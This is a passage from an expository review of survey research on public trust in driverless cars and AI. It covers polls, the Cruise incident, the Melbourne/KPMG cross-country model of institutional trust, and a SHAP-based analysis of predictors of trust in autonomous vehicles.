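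Gorine and Khan also interviewed eight people with knowledge of cybersecurity and autonomous technology. One compared a company's history to "a reference check", and one called a government-approved framework the backbone of public trust. Regulators can help customers check a company's history by requiring the company to publish its record.

### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable, and 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

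Of the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to try a ride. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March and found that about one in fourteen had ridden in one.

Other polls give different figures partly because they ask about different things. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in May, 32% of 1,112 US adults were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, while 23% in Pew's survey would be at least somewhat comfortable as passengers. People can be enthusiastic about the technology's development without wanting to ride in the cars.

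In a YouGov survey of 1,002 US adults, 22% trusted driverless taxis a great deal or a fair amount. If price and convenience were the same, 78% would choose a human driver. Asking which they would choose is a stricter test than asking about comfort, because a person can be comfortable with driverless taxis and still prefer a human driver.

Trust also depends on what is at stake. J.D. Power reports that 54% of consumers have high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. The same person may therefore answer differently about "driverless cars" depending on the trip.

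Britons are warier than Americans on similar questions. YouGov found that 79% of 1,000 British adults had little or no trust in driverless taxis, compared with 74% in the US, and that 85% would choose a human driver. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

Fear of crashes is only part of this unease. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons' biggest fear about the cars is job losses. A man who thinks the cars are perfectly safe might object to them because his brother drives a taxi, and neither a better safety record nor a stricter road-safety regulator would change his mind.

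Low trust in driverless taxis does not rule out using them. According to The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them*, 40% of 1,000 UK adults would be likely to use a driverless taxi. In a YouGov survey, 17% of Britons said they would trust one a great deal or a fair amount. The surveys used different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

Attitudes look very different in research on autonomous taxis already in full operation. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people about one such service and found that about 66% trusted the taxis to be reliable and stable. More than 76% said that seeing more people use them increased their own trust. This may show that familiarity builds trust, but people who live near a service and answer a survey about it are unlikely to be typical of the public.

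Most residents may have no experience of driverless services even where they are available. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the previous year, although Waymo operates there.

### Who the public wants in charge

Several polls show strong demand for oversight. In a March 2026 BMG Research survey of 1,540 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain, a clear majority wanted the government and regulators to act before companies expand driverless taxi services, according to Highways News' *Britons ‘cautious but curious’ about driverless taxis*. In Texas, where driverless taxis already operate, *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) describes a similar mix of support for the vehicles and demands for stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

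People can want regulation without trusting regulators. One Texan may want strict rules because she thinks the state's inspectors do excellent work, while another may want them because he thinks the companies are reckless, even though he doubts the state would enforce any rules. Both would tell a pollster that they favour stronger standards, but only the woman is likely to feel safer once the rules exist. Counting both as trusting regulators would make any link between that trust and willingness to ride harder to detect.

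Trust in companies also varies with the task. In a Greater London Authority poll, 29% of Londoners supported autonomous passenger vehicles in the city, 42% opposed them, and 29% said they were likely to use them. Only 17% would trust the companies to collect and analyse personal data. Some Londoners would evidently ride with a company that they would not trust with their data. This fits Waung and colleagues' finding that worries about privacy and worries about driving involve different kinds of trust.

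These polls cover driverless vehicles or companies in general, so they cannot show whether people trust one firm more than another. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* follows a single firm and reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, while the share who would consider using it rose. The two trends may involve different people. Residents of cities where Waymo has just launched may start to consider it, while people elsewhere know it only from news about traffic jams and accidents.

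### Whether accidents damage one firm or the whole industry

The Cruise case of 2023 involved both an accident and doubts about the company's honesty. That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the US, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

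An incident like this could affect trust in three ways. If people blame the firm, trust in Cruise should fall and trust in Waymo should stay the same. If they blame the technology, trust in both should fall. Trust in Waymo might even rise if people decide it is more careful than Cruise. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would need to have asked the same people about both firms before and after the accident.

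The best-known series of surveys is by AAA, the US motoring organisation, and its main question does not mention a specific company. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, the share of Americans who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. At first sight, trust fell after the Cruise accident and then partly recovered.

However, the fall seems to have begun earlier. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes a major increase in the number of drivers afraid of the vehicles, which AAA reported early in 2023, months before the accident. Cruise may have helped keep trust low in 2024, but it cannot have caused that increase.

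The recovery is also uncertain. AAA surveyed 888 adults in 2025, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 survey was about as precise, chance alone would produce a change of four points or more in about one pair of surveys in twenty. It would produce a six-point change, like the fall from 2022 to 2024, in fewer than one pair in a hundred. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that six in ten drivers were still afraid to ride in 2025.

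Two earlier crashes give somewhat better evidence of lost trust in the whole industry. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla driver died in California while using driver assistance. A few weeks later, AAA found that 73% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle, and that trust had fallen since its previous poll, according to Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*. The Tesla was not an autonomous vehicle, so people who became more afraid of driverless cars in general were probably not distinguishing between companies or kinds of technology.

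That fear varied by use. In AAA's survey a year later, 53% of US drivers said they would be comfortable with fully self-driving vehicles in some limited uses, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Drivers who used driver-assistance features were 68% more likely to trust those features. People who have used a system that works may lose less trust when they hear about one that failed, although drivers who distrusted the features were probably less likely to use them to begin with.

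Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, provided fewer than 1 million trips in 2023 and 4 million in 2024, according to Contrary Research. Much of that growth must have come from having more cars in more places, so it does not show that trust in Waymo rose. But if the Cruise case reduced trust across the industry, the loss was not large enough to stop Waymo's ridership from growing.

The experiments described above help explain how one company's conduct could damage its whole industry. The texts Waung and colleagues used were about manufacturers' priorities, yet they changed how much people trusted the vehicles' performance. Readers who learn that one company rushed its cars onto the road may assume that its competitors are under the same pressure. They might judge only that company if they already know its competitors well, but few Americans did in 2018.

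### Why trust in regulators may work differently

Trust in a carmaker is more directly relevant to a particular ride than trust in a regulator. The company chooses the sensors, writes the software and decides when the car is ready. A regulator usually sets conditions for the whole industry, so a passenger's trust in it doesn't help her choose between approved taxis, though it could affect whether she rides in any of them.

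Trust in regulators may also affect willingness to ride through other beliefs, as the overlap in the cyberattack study suggests. For example, someone might believe that cars are safe because inspectors check them, but not think about the inspectors when answering a question about safety. Trust in the regulator would then matter a great deal but appear to have little effect of its own.

Regulation and trust in companies can also substitute for each other, and companies have a reason to encourage this. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust* argues that the industry builds public trust partly so that it can manage testing and deployment without interference from regulators. People who trust carmakers completely may see little need for a regulator. Trust in the regulator should matter most to people who doubt the companies but think they are competently regulated. An average across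 both groups would hide this difference, so a study would have to test whether the effect of trusting regulators depends on how much people trust the companies.

A regulator's reputation for independence matters too. UM-Dearborn cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose grounding led to scrutiny of aviation regulators' relationship with the industry. If people think a regulator is too close to the companies it oversees, trust in the regulator and trust in the companies will rise and fall together, and a survey could hardly separate their effects.

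The public mostly hears about regulators when something has gone wrong. California's suspension of Cruise showed that its regulator would act against an unsafe company, but also that a company with permits had been unsafe. Some residents may have felt more confident in the companies that kept their permits, while others may have wondered why the state had approved Cruise at all. If both reactions were common, average trust in driverless cars could stay the same even though the suspension had changed many people's minds.

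## Trust in institutions and trust in AI systems across countries

Most studies of driverless cars cover only one or two countries, but for their report on AI, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. They concluded that people's faith in safeguards and institutions predicts trust in AI better than the benefits they expect, the risks they see or how much they know about AI.

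This makes institutional trust look far more important than the studies of carmakers and regulators suggested. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured trust.

### How the Melbourne and KPMG survey worked

Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran the survey online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The university, KPMG Australia and KPMG International funded it. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI, so the study's recommendation that organisations invest in AI governance suits its business. The researchers say they worked independently.

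Between 1,001 and 1,098 people took part in each country. A commercial panel company recruited them to match the adult population on age, gender and region.

Each person read a short description of one randomly assigned subject and then answered questions about it. The four subjects, none of which was a vehicle, were AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, and AI that helps managers hire and promote staff.

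The trust questions measured how willing people were to rely on the system's output, give it information about themselves and trust it in general. This fits the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Of the respondents, 46% were willing to trust AI, and 72% accepted its use at least moderately.

Healthcare AI was the most trusted of the four in 42 of the 47 countries. Across the sample, 52% were willing to trust it, compared with 42% for hiring software. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the lead partly to people's trust in doctors, which would be a case of trust transfer. But the two systems also differ in what they offer, since a patient stands to gain from a better diagnosis, while a job applicant may lose a job because of a low score.

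### What the path model shows

Gillespie and colleagues used structural equation modelling, a method that estimates many connected paths at once and allows for measurement error. Their model has four predictors:

- **Institutional:** belief that current safeguards are adequate, and confidence in organisations to use AI in the public's interest.
- **Motivational:** the benefits people expect from AI.
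- **Knowledge:** AI literacy, which covers understanding, self-rated skill and training.
- **Uncertainty:** the risks that worry people.

Each predictor can affect acceptance both directly and through trust. The path coefficient from trust to acceptance is 0.43, so a predictor's total effect on acceptance is its path coefficient to trust times 0.43, plus its direct path coefficient. For the institutional predictor, this is 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.17, or about 0.44.

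| Predictor | Path to trust | Effect on acceptance through trust | Direct path to acceptance | Total effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional safeguards and confidence | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Someone who scores one standard deviation higher on the institutional measure than a person with average trust in AI, but is otherwise the same in expected benefits, perceived risks and knowledge of AI, is predicted by the model to trust AI more than about 73% of people do. If the two differed by one standard deviation only in expected benefits, the figure would be about 59%.

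The institutional predictor's path to trust is 2.7 times as large as that of expected benefits, but its total effect on acceptance is only 1.4 times as large. Trust mediates most of the institutional predictor's effect on acceptance, but less than half of the effect of expected benefits. For example, someone who doubts that anyone controls AI companies may still approve of software that finds tumours early.

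Perceived risks matter surprisingly little, which fits Liu and colleagues' results on automated driving.

The four predictors together explain 79% of the variation in trust, and the model fits well (CFI = 0.94, RMSEA = 0.03). A similar model of the team's 2022 survey gave similar results. Gillespie and colleagues call the predictors "drivers" of trust but warn that a survey taken at a single time cannot establish causes.

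The model also does not compare institutional trust with technology affinity. AI literacy is closer to competence than to enjoyment. The survey's closest measure of affinity is interest in learning more about AI, which 83% of people had. This interest correlated at 0.48 with knowledge and skill, but it is not one of the model's four predictors. We can therefore infer little from the gap between 0.62 and 0.11 about whether technology enthusiasts trust AI more than people who trust institutions do.

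### What the institutional measure combines

The first half of the institutional measure consists of four statements about safeguards: that there is adequate regulation, that current law helps make AI safe, that governance processes protect against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. The last statement is close to a measure of trust itself.

The second half measures people's confidence in five kinds of organisation to develop and use AI in the public's interest: the national government, big technology companies, commercial organisations such as banks and shops, universities and research institutions, and healthcare institutions.

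The score combines all of these, so the 0.62 cannot show whether trust in companies or trust in regulators matters more. The measure also has no question about trust in regulators as such, since people rated the government as a developer and user of AI.

The study's correlations let us roughly separate two predictors of trust in AI: the belief that safeguards are adequate and confidence in organisations. Trust in AI correlated at 0.67 with the belief about safeguards and at 0.54 with confidence in organisations, and the two predictors correlated at 0.51 with each other. In a regression with only these two predictors, the coefficients are about 0.53 for safeguards and 0.27 for confidence in organisations. The belief that safeguards are adequate therefore seems to matter about twice as much as confidence in organisations.

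However, the belief that safeguards are adequate cannot come mainly from knowing the rules. While 43% of people thought safeguards were adequate, 83% knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Even if the other 17% all thought safeguards were adequate, at least a quarter of all respondents must have thought so without knowing of any such rule.

People in countries covered by the European Union's AI Act were no more likely to know of AI rules, or to think them adequate, than people in other advanced economies. The act entered into force in August 2024, but its first obligations did not apply until February 2025, just after the survey.

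Many respondents were probably expressing a general impression that somebody has AI under control. This is still structural assurance, since a belief in safeguards can reassure people whether or not it is well informed. If so, passing a law may not raise trust unless people hear about it.

### Confidence in different kinds of organisation

People had the most confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest. The table shows the share who reported moderate, high or very high confidence in each kind of organisation.

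| Organisation | Advanced economies | Emerging economies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and healthcare institutions | 78–80% | 85–88% | 5–10 |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% | 20 |
| Commercial organisations | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| National government | 58% | 65% | 7 |

These figures look high because they include people with moderate confidence. In advanced economies, only 30% of people had high or very high confidence in big technology companies, while 36% had low confidence. For their government, the shares were 26% and 42%.

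The two groups of countries differ most in their confidence in big technology companies. More than 90% of people in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had at least moderate confidence in them, compared with 46% in New Zealand. Confidence in government varies at least as much from country to country but follows the economic divide less closely. At least half of people in the United States, Japan and Italy lacked confidence in their government, as did at least half in Argentina, Colombia and Romania. Most people in Norway and Singapore had confidence in theirs, as did most people in China and India.

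When Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system, each measure had the support of most respondents, ranging from 74% for assurance by an independent third party to 86% for the right to keep one's data out of the system.

This seems to conflict with Koester and Salge's results in favour of outside certifiers. But their participants had to choose between products, so preferring one safeguard meant giving up something else. People can agree that a safeguard would help without giving anything up, and 74% is still a large majority.

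### Advanced and emerging economies

Gillespie and colleagues used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide 47 countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies. People in the emerging economies trusted AI more and viewed the rules around it more favorably.

| Share of people who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Are willing to trust AI | 39% | 57% |
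| Accept its use at least moderately | 65% | 84% |
| Think current safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Expect benefits from AI | 79% | 90% |
| Have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |
| Feel worried about AI | 64% | 56% |

Willingness to trust AI systems ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Belief that safeguards were adequate ranged from 23% in New Zealand, Finland and Japan to 73% in India.

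Countries with higher trust in AI also tend to have stronger belief in safeguards. In the study's country averages, the correlation between the two is about 0.91 across all 47 countries. It is about 0.73 among the 30 advanced economies alone, so the link does not only reflect differences between rich and poor countries.

Correlations between country averages are usually higher than correlations between individuals, because averaging removes most of the differences between people in the same country. Country-level correlations also leave more room for other explanations. For example, people in emerging economies also expect more benefits from AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI can do more good where people lack services, such as where doctors are scarce. A government that promotes AI enthusiastically might also raise both trust in the technology and confidence in the rules.

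The path model pools respondents from every country, so its coefficient of 0.62 mixes two patterns. Finns who think the rules are adequate trust AI more than other Finns do, and Indians on average think better of both the rules and AI than Finns do. Only the first pattern helps much in predicting what would happen if one country's residents gained confidence in its rules.

People in some countries may also be more likely to agree with any statement, which would raise their scores on both measures. This tendency probably isn't the whole explanation, because people in emerging economies reported more trust but less worry.

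The samples from emerging economies are the study's weakest point. Online panels there reach people who are younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. In the Indian sample, 87% had a university degree, compared with 44% in the Australian one. When Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, the differences between countries remained.

That adjustment helps, but it cannot account for the views of people the panels never reached. Only about 130 Indian respondents had no degree, and all of them were online, so the finding that most Indians trust AI mainly describes graduates.

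Income is also related to trust within countries. Among people with high incomes, 69% thought existing regulation was adequate, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. High earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI. A comfortable life may make people more confident in both institutions and technology, which would explain some of the correlation between the two kinds of trust.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

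The Pew Research Center measures trust in regulators more directly, by asking people whether a government can regulate AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, report that a median of 55% across 25 countries trusted their own country to do so.

In the same research, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 32% did not trust their country to regulate AI. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece. According to IT-Online, the surveys were nationally representative and covered 28,333 adults in the 24 countries other than the United States. The results therefore support, with better samples, the Melbourne study's finding of high confidence in India and low confidence in Greece, although the questions differed.

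People often use AI products from abroad, so foreign regulators matter too. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with medians of 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A Greek who expects little from the national government may still feel protected by the EU. In the Melbourne survey, 76% of people wanted international regulation of AI, and 69% wanted regulation by their own government.

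*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on the February 2026 Pew survey that also covered driverless cars, reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in companies (Pew Research Center, 2026).

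The averages hide large changes within parties. The table shows the share of people with little or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Group | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 61% | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% | 59% | 65% |

Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. The share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government rose by 20 points, while the share who lacked confidence in companies rose by only 6. Many Democrats must therefore have lost confidence in the government without changing their minds about companies.

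Researchers could also use the shift to test whether confidence in regulators strongly affects trust in AI. If it does, Democrats' trust in AI systems should have fallen since 2024 compared with Republicans'. The test would require people's ratings of the systems themselves from both years.

Confidence in a regulator can depend on who runs the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of US adults in an AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

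Low confidence in the regulator has not reduced demand for regulation, as polls on driverless taxis also suggested. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Americans most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

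In the Melbourne survey, by contrast, a dedicated independent regulator was the least popular option. But respondents rated each option separately, and even that option had 64% support. Americans may prefer independent experts partly because few of them have confidence in either the government or the companies.

### Trust in government and trust in companies can pull apart

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 to measure trust in the government, AI companies and AI technology separately. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, including slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies or the technology more were less likely to support such restrictions.

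Trust in the government and trust in companies therefore have opposite links with support for regulation, which an average of the two could hide.

The result also makes the Melbourne measure harder to interpret. People may call current safeguards adequate because they think inspectors do a good job, or because they trust companies and want the government to stay out. In India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, most people thought there was already too much regulation of AI, and most also thought safeguards were adequate. Some of them may have meant that the safeguards were more than enough.

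Interviews suggest that people can distinguish a system from the organisations around it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* reports interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school. Institutional accountability emerged as an influence on whether people would rely on AI, rather than as part of their judgement of the AI itself. The paper also cites interviews with users of AI health apps, who separated their confidence in an app's output from their trust in the company and from endorsement by professionals or regulators.

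### When distrust of people favours AI

In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) propose that people who find others biased or unreliable turn to AI because it seems more neutral or competent, which they call "deferred trust". If some people were simply more trusting than others, we would instead expect those who trust other people more to also trust AI more.

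One study included 55 psychology and nursing students at a Colombian university, 45 of them women. The students first rated their trust in AI and in various kinds of people. They then read 30 situations and chose a guide for each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The situations included finding the year the light bulb was invented and wanting revenge.

The students chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28% of the time. They mostly preferred the chatbot for factual questions and people for social and moral ones. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less chose the chatbot more often.

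The format of the experiment could produce this result without any transfer of trust. Each student had to pick one guide, so a student who rejected the people had only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. For example, if two students both rate their trust in AI at 3 out of 5, the one who rates her trust in adults at 5 may ask an adult, while the one who rates it at 2 may ask the chatbot.

The statistical results are also fragile. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas fitted a separate model to each of the 150 combinations of guide and situation, all with data from the same 55 students. Flexible models like these can find patterns in a small sample that would not appear in a new one.

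Two further results limit what we can conclude about distrust from the study. On average, the students trusted adults (3.7 out of 5) and peers (3.6) more than AI (3.2), so few can have distrusted people in general. Trust in priests averaged only 2.5, but students who avoid priests may be secular rather than distrustful. Students who trusted AI more also tended to use technology less, the opposite of what we would expect if technology affinity strongly increased trust in AI.

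The Melbourne survey offers a rough check on whether distrust of institutions, rather than of individuals, favours AI. If it did, trust in AI should be higher in countries where people doubt their government. Trust in AI averaged 3.9 on a seven-point scale in the 13 countries where at least half of people lacked confidence in their government to use AI well, 4.7 in the six countries that the study singles out for high confidence, and 4.0 in the other 28. Trust in AI was therefore no higher where people doubted their government, though it was only slightly lower than in the 28 countries in the middle.

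Both findings can hold because ratings of trust in organisations and in AI rise together when people score each separately, whereas a choice between a person and a machine depends on which of the two people trust more. A passenger who is afraid of being alone with a driver she doesn't know might prefer a driverless taxi even though she has ordinary doubts about its software. Such passengers are probably a minority, since most Americans in a YouGov poll said they would choose a human driver.

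## Which attitudes predict trust best, and why studies disagree

In the Melbourne survey, faith in institutions and safeguards predicted trust in AI far better than perceived risks or expected benefits did. The order was nearly reversed in the broadest survey of personal characteristics and driverless cars, where beliefs about the cars' risks and benefits came first, followed by trust in companies and government, with liking for technology lower still. Much of this disagreement comes from which questions the researchers asked and how they analysed the answers.

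### A survey with 130 predictors

Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 1,457 people aged 18 to 35. Most were students at one large US university, 74% were women, and the average age was 20.7. They read a short, unbranded description of cars that drive without human intervention, then answered questions for about 18 minutes.

The questions covered personality, cultural values, driving style, anxiety about driving, knowledge of autonomous vehicles, attitudes to technology and trust in three institutions. Another 19 covered the vehicles' risks and benefits, including one about the overall balance between them. Removing redundant questions left 130 predictors.

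Kaufman and colleagues measured trust with ten statements, for example that the respondent would trust an autonomous vehicle, feel safe in one and recommend one to family and friends. They reverse-scored the two statements about danger to the rider and to other people. They then divided respondents at the middle of the scale into a high-trust group (44.5%) and a low-trust group.

A random forest was the most accurate method for predicting whether a person had high or low trust. It consists of many decision trees, each of which classifies a respondent through a series of tests, such as whether she rated her trust in technology companies above 3. The forest then predicts whichever group most of the trees chose. The researchers trained it on four-fifths of the respondents and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in a test group.

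The forest reached a balanced accuracy of 85.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high-trust people and the share of low-trust people that the model identifies correctly. Guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 84.0%, so complicated combinations of attitudes added little.

Kaufman and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only some of the predictors. The last column gives the correlation with the trust score that would produce the same accuracy if both sets of scores followed a bell curve.

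| Predictors in the model | Balanced accuracy | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 130 | 85.8% | 0.90 |
| Risk and benefit questions only | 84.6% | 0.89 |
| Everything else | 73.8% | 0.68 |

The risk and benefit questions alone predicted trust almost as well as they did combined with all the other predictors. The other predictors were also fairly accurate on their own, so most of the information they provide about a person's trust must also be contained in the answers about risks and benefits.

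Without the risk and benefit questions, the model's strongest predictors were trust in technology companies and trust in carmakers. The next strongest were the belief that autonomous vehicles are feasible, knowing what they are for, and trust in government. The highest-ranked psychological trait, a preference for predictability, was tenth, and no question about driving style reached the top 20.

Personality predicted trust less well in Kaufman and colleagues' study than in the layered model that Kraus and colleagues proposed. Kaufman and colleagues used only two questions per Big Five trait, which is a weak measure. But the high-trust and low-trust groups differed by only 0.17 standard deviations on neuroticism and 0.08 on openness, so a better questionnaire would probably not have made either trait a strong predictor.

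### How SHAP divides the credit

Kaufman and colleagues ranked the predictors with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which calculates how much each predictor contributes to the gap between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide winnings fairly among players who cooperate.

Suppose a model gives the average student a 45% chance of being in the high-trust group. One student believes that driverless cars prevent crashes, and she also trusts technology companies. The model would give her a 70% chance based on the first attitude alone, 60% based on the second alone, and 80% based on both.

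If the model is given her belief about crashes first, that answer adds 25 points and her trust in companies adds 10. In the other order, trust in companies adds 15 and the belief about crashes adds 20. SHAP averages the two orders, so the belief about crashes gets 22.5 points and trust in companies gets 12.5, which together make up the whole 35-point gap.

With more predictors, SHAP averages over every possible order. The credit for predictor *i* is

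φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of predictors, *S* is any set of predictors that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of predictors in it, and v(S) is the prediction based on it. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is how much the prediction changes when *i* is added to *S*. To rank the predictors, researchers average the absolute value of each one's credit across respondents.

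The overall balance of risk and benefit ranked first in the full model. The beliefs that the cars reduce crashes, are easy to use and make driving more fun came next, followed by worry about giving up control. Trust in technology companies ranked 8th, trust in carmakers 10th and trust in government 14th.

Twelve of the survey's 19 questions about risks or benefits were among the top 20 predictors, as were all three of its questions about institutions. The survey asked more questions about risks and benefits, so their higher count in the top 20 is a poor measure of their importance.

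SHAP also splits credit between predictors that carry the same information. Suppose everyone answers two similar questions identically. If either answer alone raises a prediction by 20 points, and both together also raise it by 20, SHAP gives each question 10 points. An unrelated question worth 15 points would then rank above both, although the attitude behind the two similar questions matters more.

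Three questions about institutions share credit in this way, with one another and with the questions about risk and benefit. When Kaufman and colleagues removed the risk and benefit questions, trust in technology companies rose in rank from 8th to 1st, trust in carmakers from 10th to 2nd and trust in government from 14th to 5th, although the students' answers had not changed. A SHAP rank therefore describes how one model uses one set of questions. It does not measure how much trust in a carmaker's cars would rise if the company's reputation improved.

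*Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* describes an earlier survey of 1,054 US adults in which SHAP credit differed considerably from simple correlation. The survey measured trust with one question, and another model built from decision trees predicted it with 85.5% accuracy. Perceived benefit ranked first in SHAP credit, perceived risk second and eagerness to adopt new technology fifth. Eagerness correlated slightly more strongly with trust (0.42) than perceived risk did (−0.37), but risk received about 2.3 times as much SHAP credit. Eagerness probably lost credit because it overlapped with other predictors, such as knowledge of the cars.

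The researchers had already removed one of each pair of strongly correlated predictors. Age and years of driving correlated at 0.88, so they dropped age. In their model, people with more driving experience trusted autonomous vehicles less, but this may simply mean that older people trusted them less. The survey also had no question about trust in companies or regulators, so institutional trust could not appear in the ranking.

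### Affinity and institutional trust in the same sample

Kaufman and colleagues also compared the high-trust and low-trust groups on each question separately, which avoids the problem of shared credit. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which can be converted to a rough correlation with *r* = *d* ÷ √(*d*² + 4) when the two groups are about equal in size. For trust in technology companies, *d* is 0.91, so *r* is about 0.41.

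| Question | Cohen's *d* | Approximate *r* | SHAP rank in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall balance of risk and benefit | 1.66 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Autonomous vehicles can reduce crashes | 1.12 | 0.49 | 2 |
| Trust in technology companies | 0.91 | 0.41 | 8 |
| Trust in carmakers | 0.79 | 0.37 | 10 |
| Quick to adopt new technology | 0.65 | 0.31 | 17 |
| Trust in government | 0.59 | 0.28 | 14 |
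| Enjoys learning about technology | 0.55 | 0.27 | Below 20 |
| Sees self as technology-oriented | 0.46 | 0.22 | Below 20 |
| Enjoys analysing technology | 0.33 | 0.16 | Below 20 |

These correlations are too low because dividing students into two groups treats a student just above the middle of the trust scale the same as one at the top. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the split reduces each correlation by about a fifth. The correlation with the full trust score would then be about 0.52 for trust in technology companies, 0.39 for quick adoption and 0.20 for enjoying analysis.

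The quick-adoption question is the strongest of the four that appear to make up the survey's measure of affinity. Kaufman and colleagues credit the four to the ATI scale and give "I am quick to incorporate new technologies into my life" as their example, but that statement is not among the scale's nine published items. *Psychometric Properties and Validation of the Chinese Adaption* quotes the key phrases of all nine, and none is about how quickly a person adopts something new.

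The difference matters because Franke and colleagues built the scale to measure close engagement with technology rather than early purchase. Quick adoption is closer to what the Technology Readiness Index measures, and it overlaps with acceptance because a student who says she adopts new technology quickly has nearly said she would try a driverless taxi.

Of the four attitudes, enjoying the analysis of technology is closest to the published ATI scale, and its correlation with trust is only about half as large. That helps explain why studies of affinity disagree. Eagerness to adopt had similar correlations with trust in both US surveys (about 0.39 and 0.42), while the dermatologists' ATI scores had no detectable link with their trust in a diagnostic system.

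### Why institutions came first in one survey and not the other

Each survey's strongest predictor was the one closest in meaning to its measure of trust. The Melbourne researchers' institutional measure included a statement about feeling comfortable with AI. Kaufman and colleagues asked about trust in technology companies, carmakers and government in general, and in their survey the overlap was between risk and trust instead. Students who said that autonomous vehicles do more harm than good could hardly disagree, a few questions later, that the vehicles would be dangerous.

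The two surveys explained trust about equally well. The four predictors in the Melbourne model explained 79% of the variation in trust, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.89, the same as for Kaufman and colleagues' risk and benefit questions. That is about as high as the correlation we would expect between two versions of the same questionnaire.

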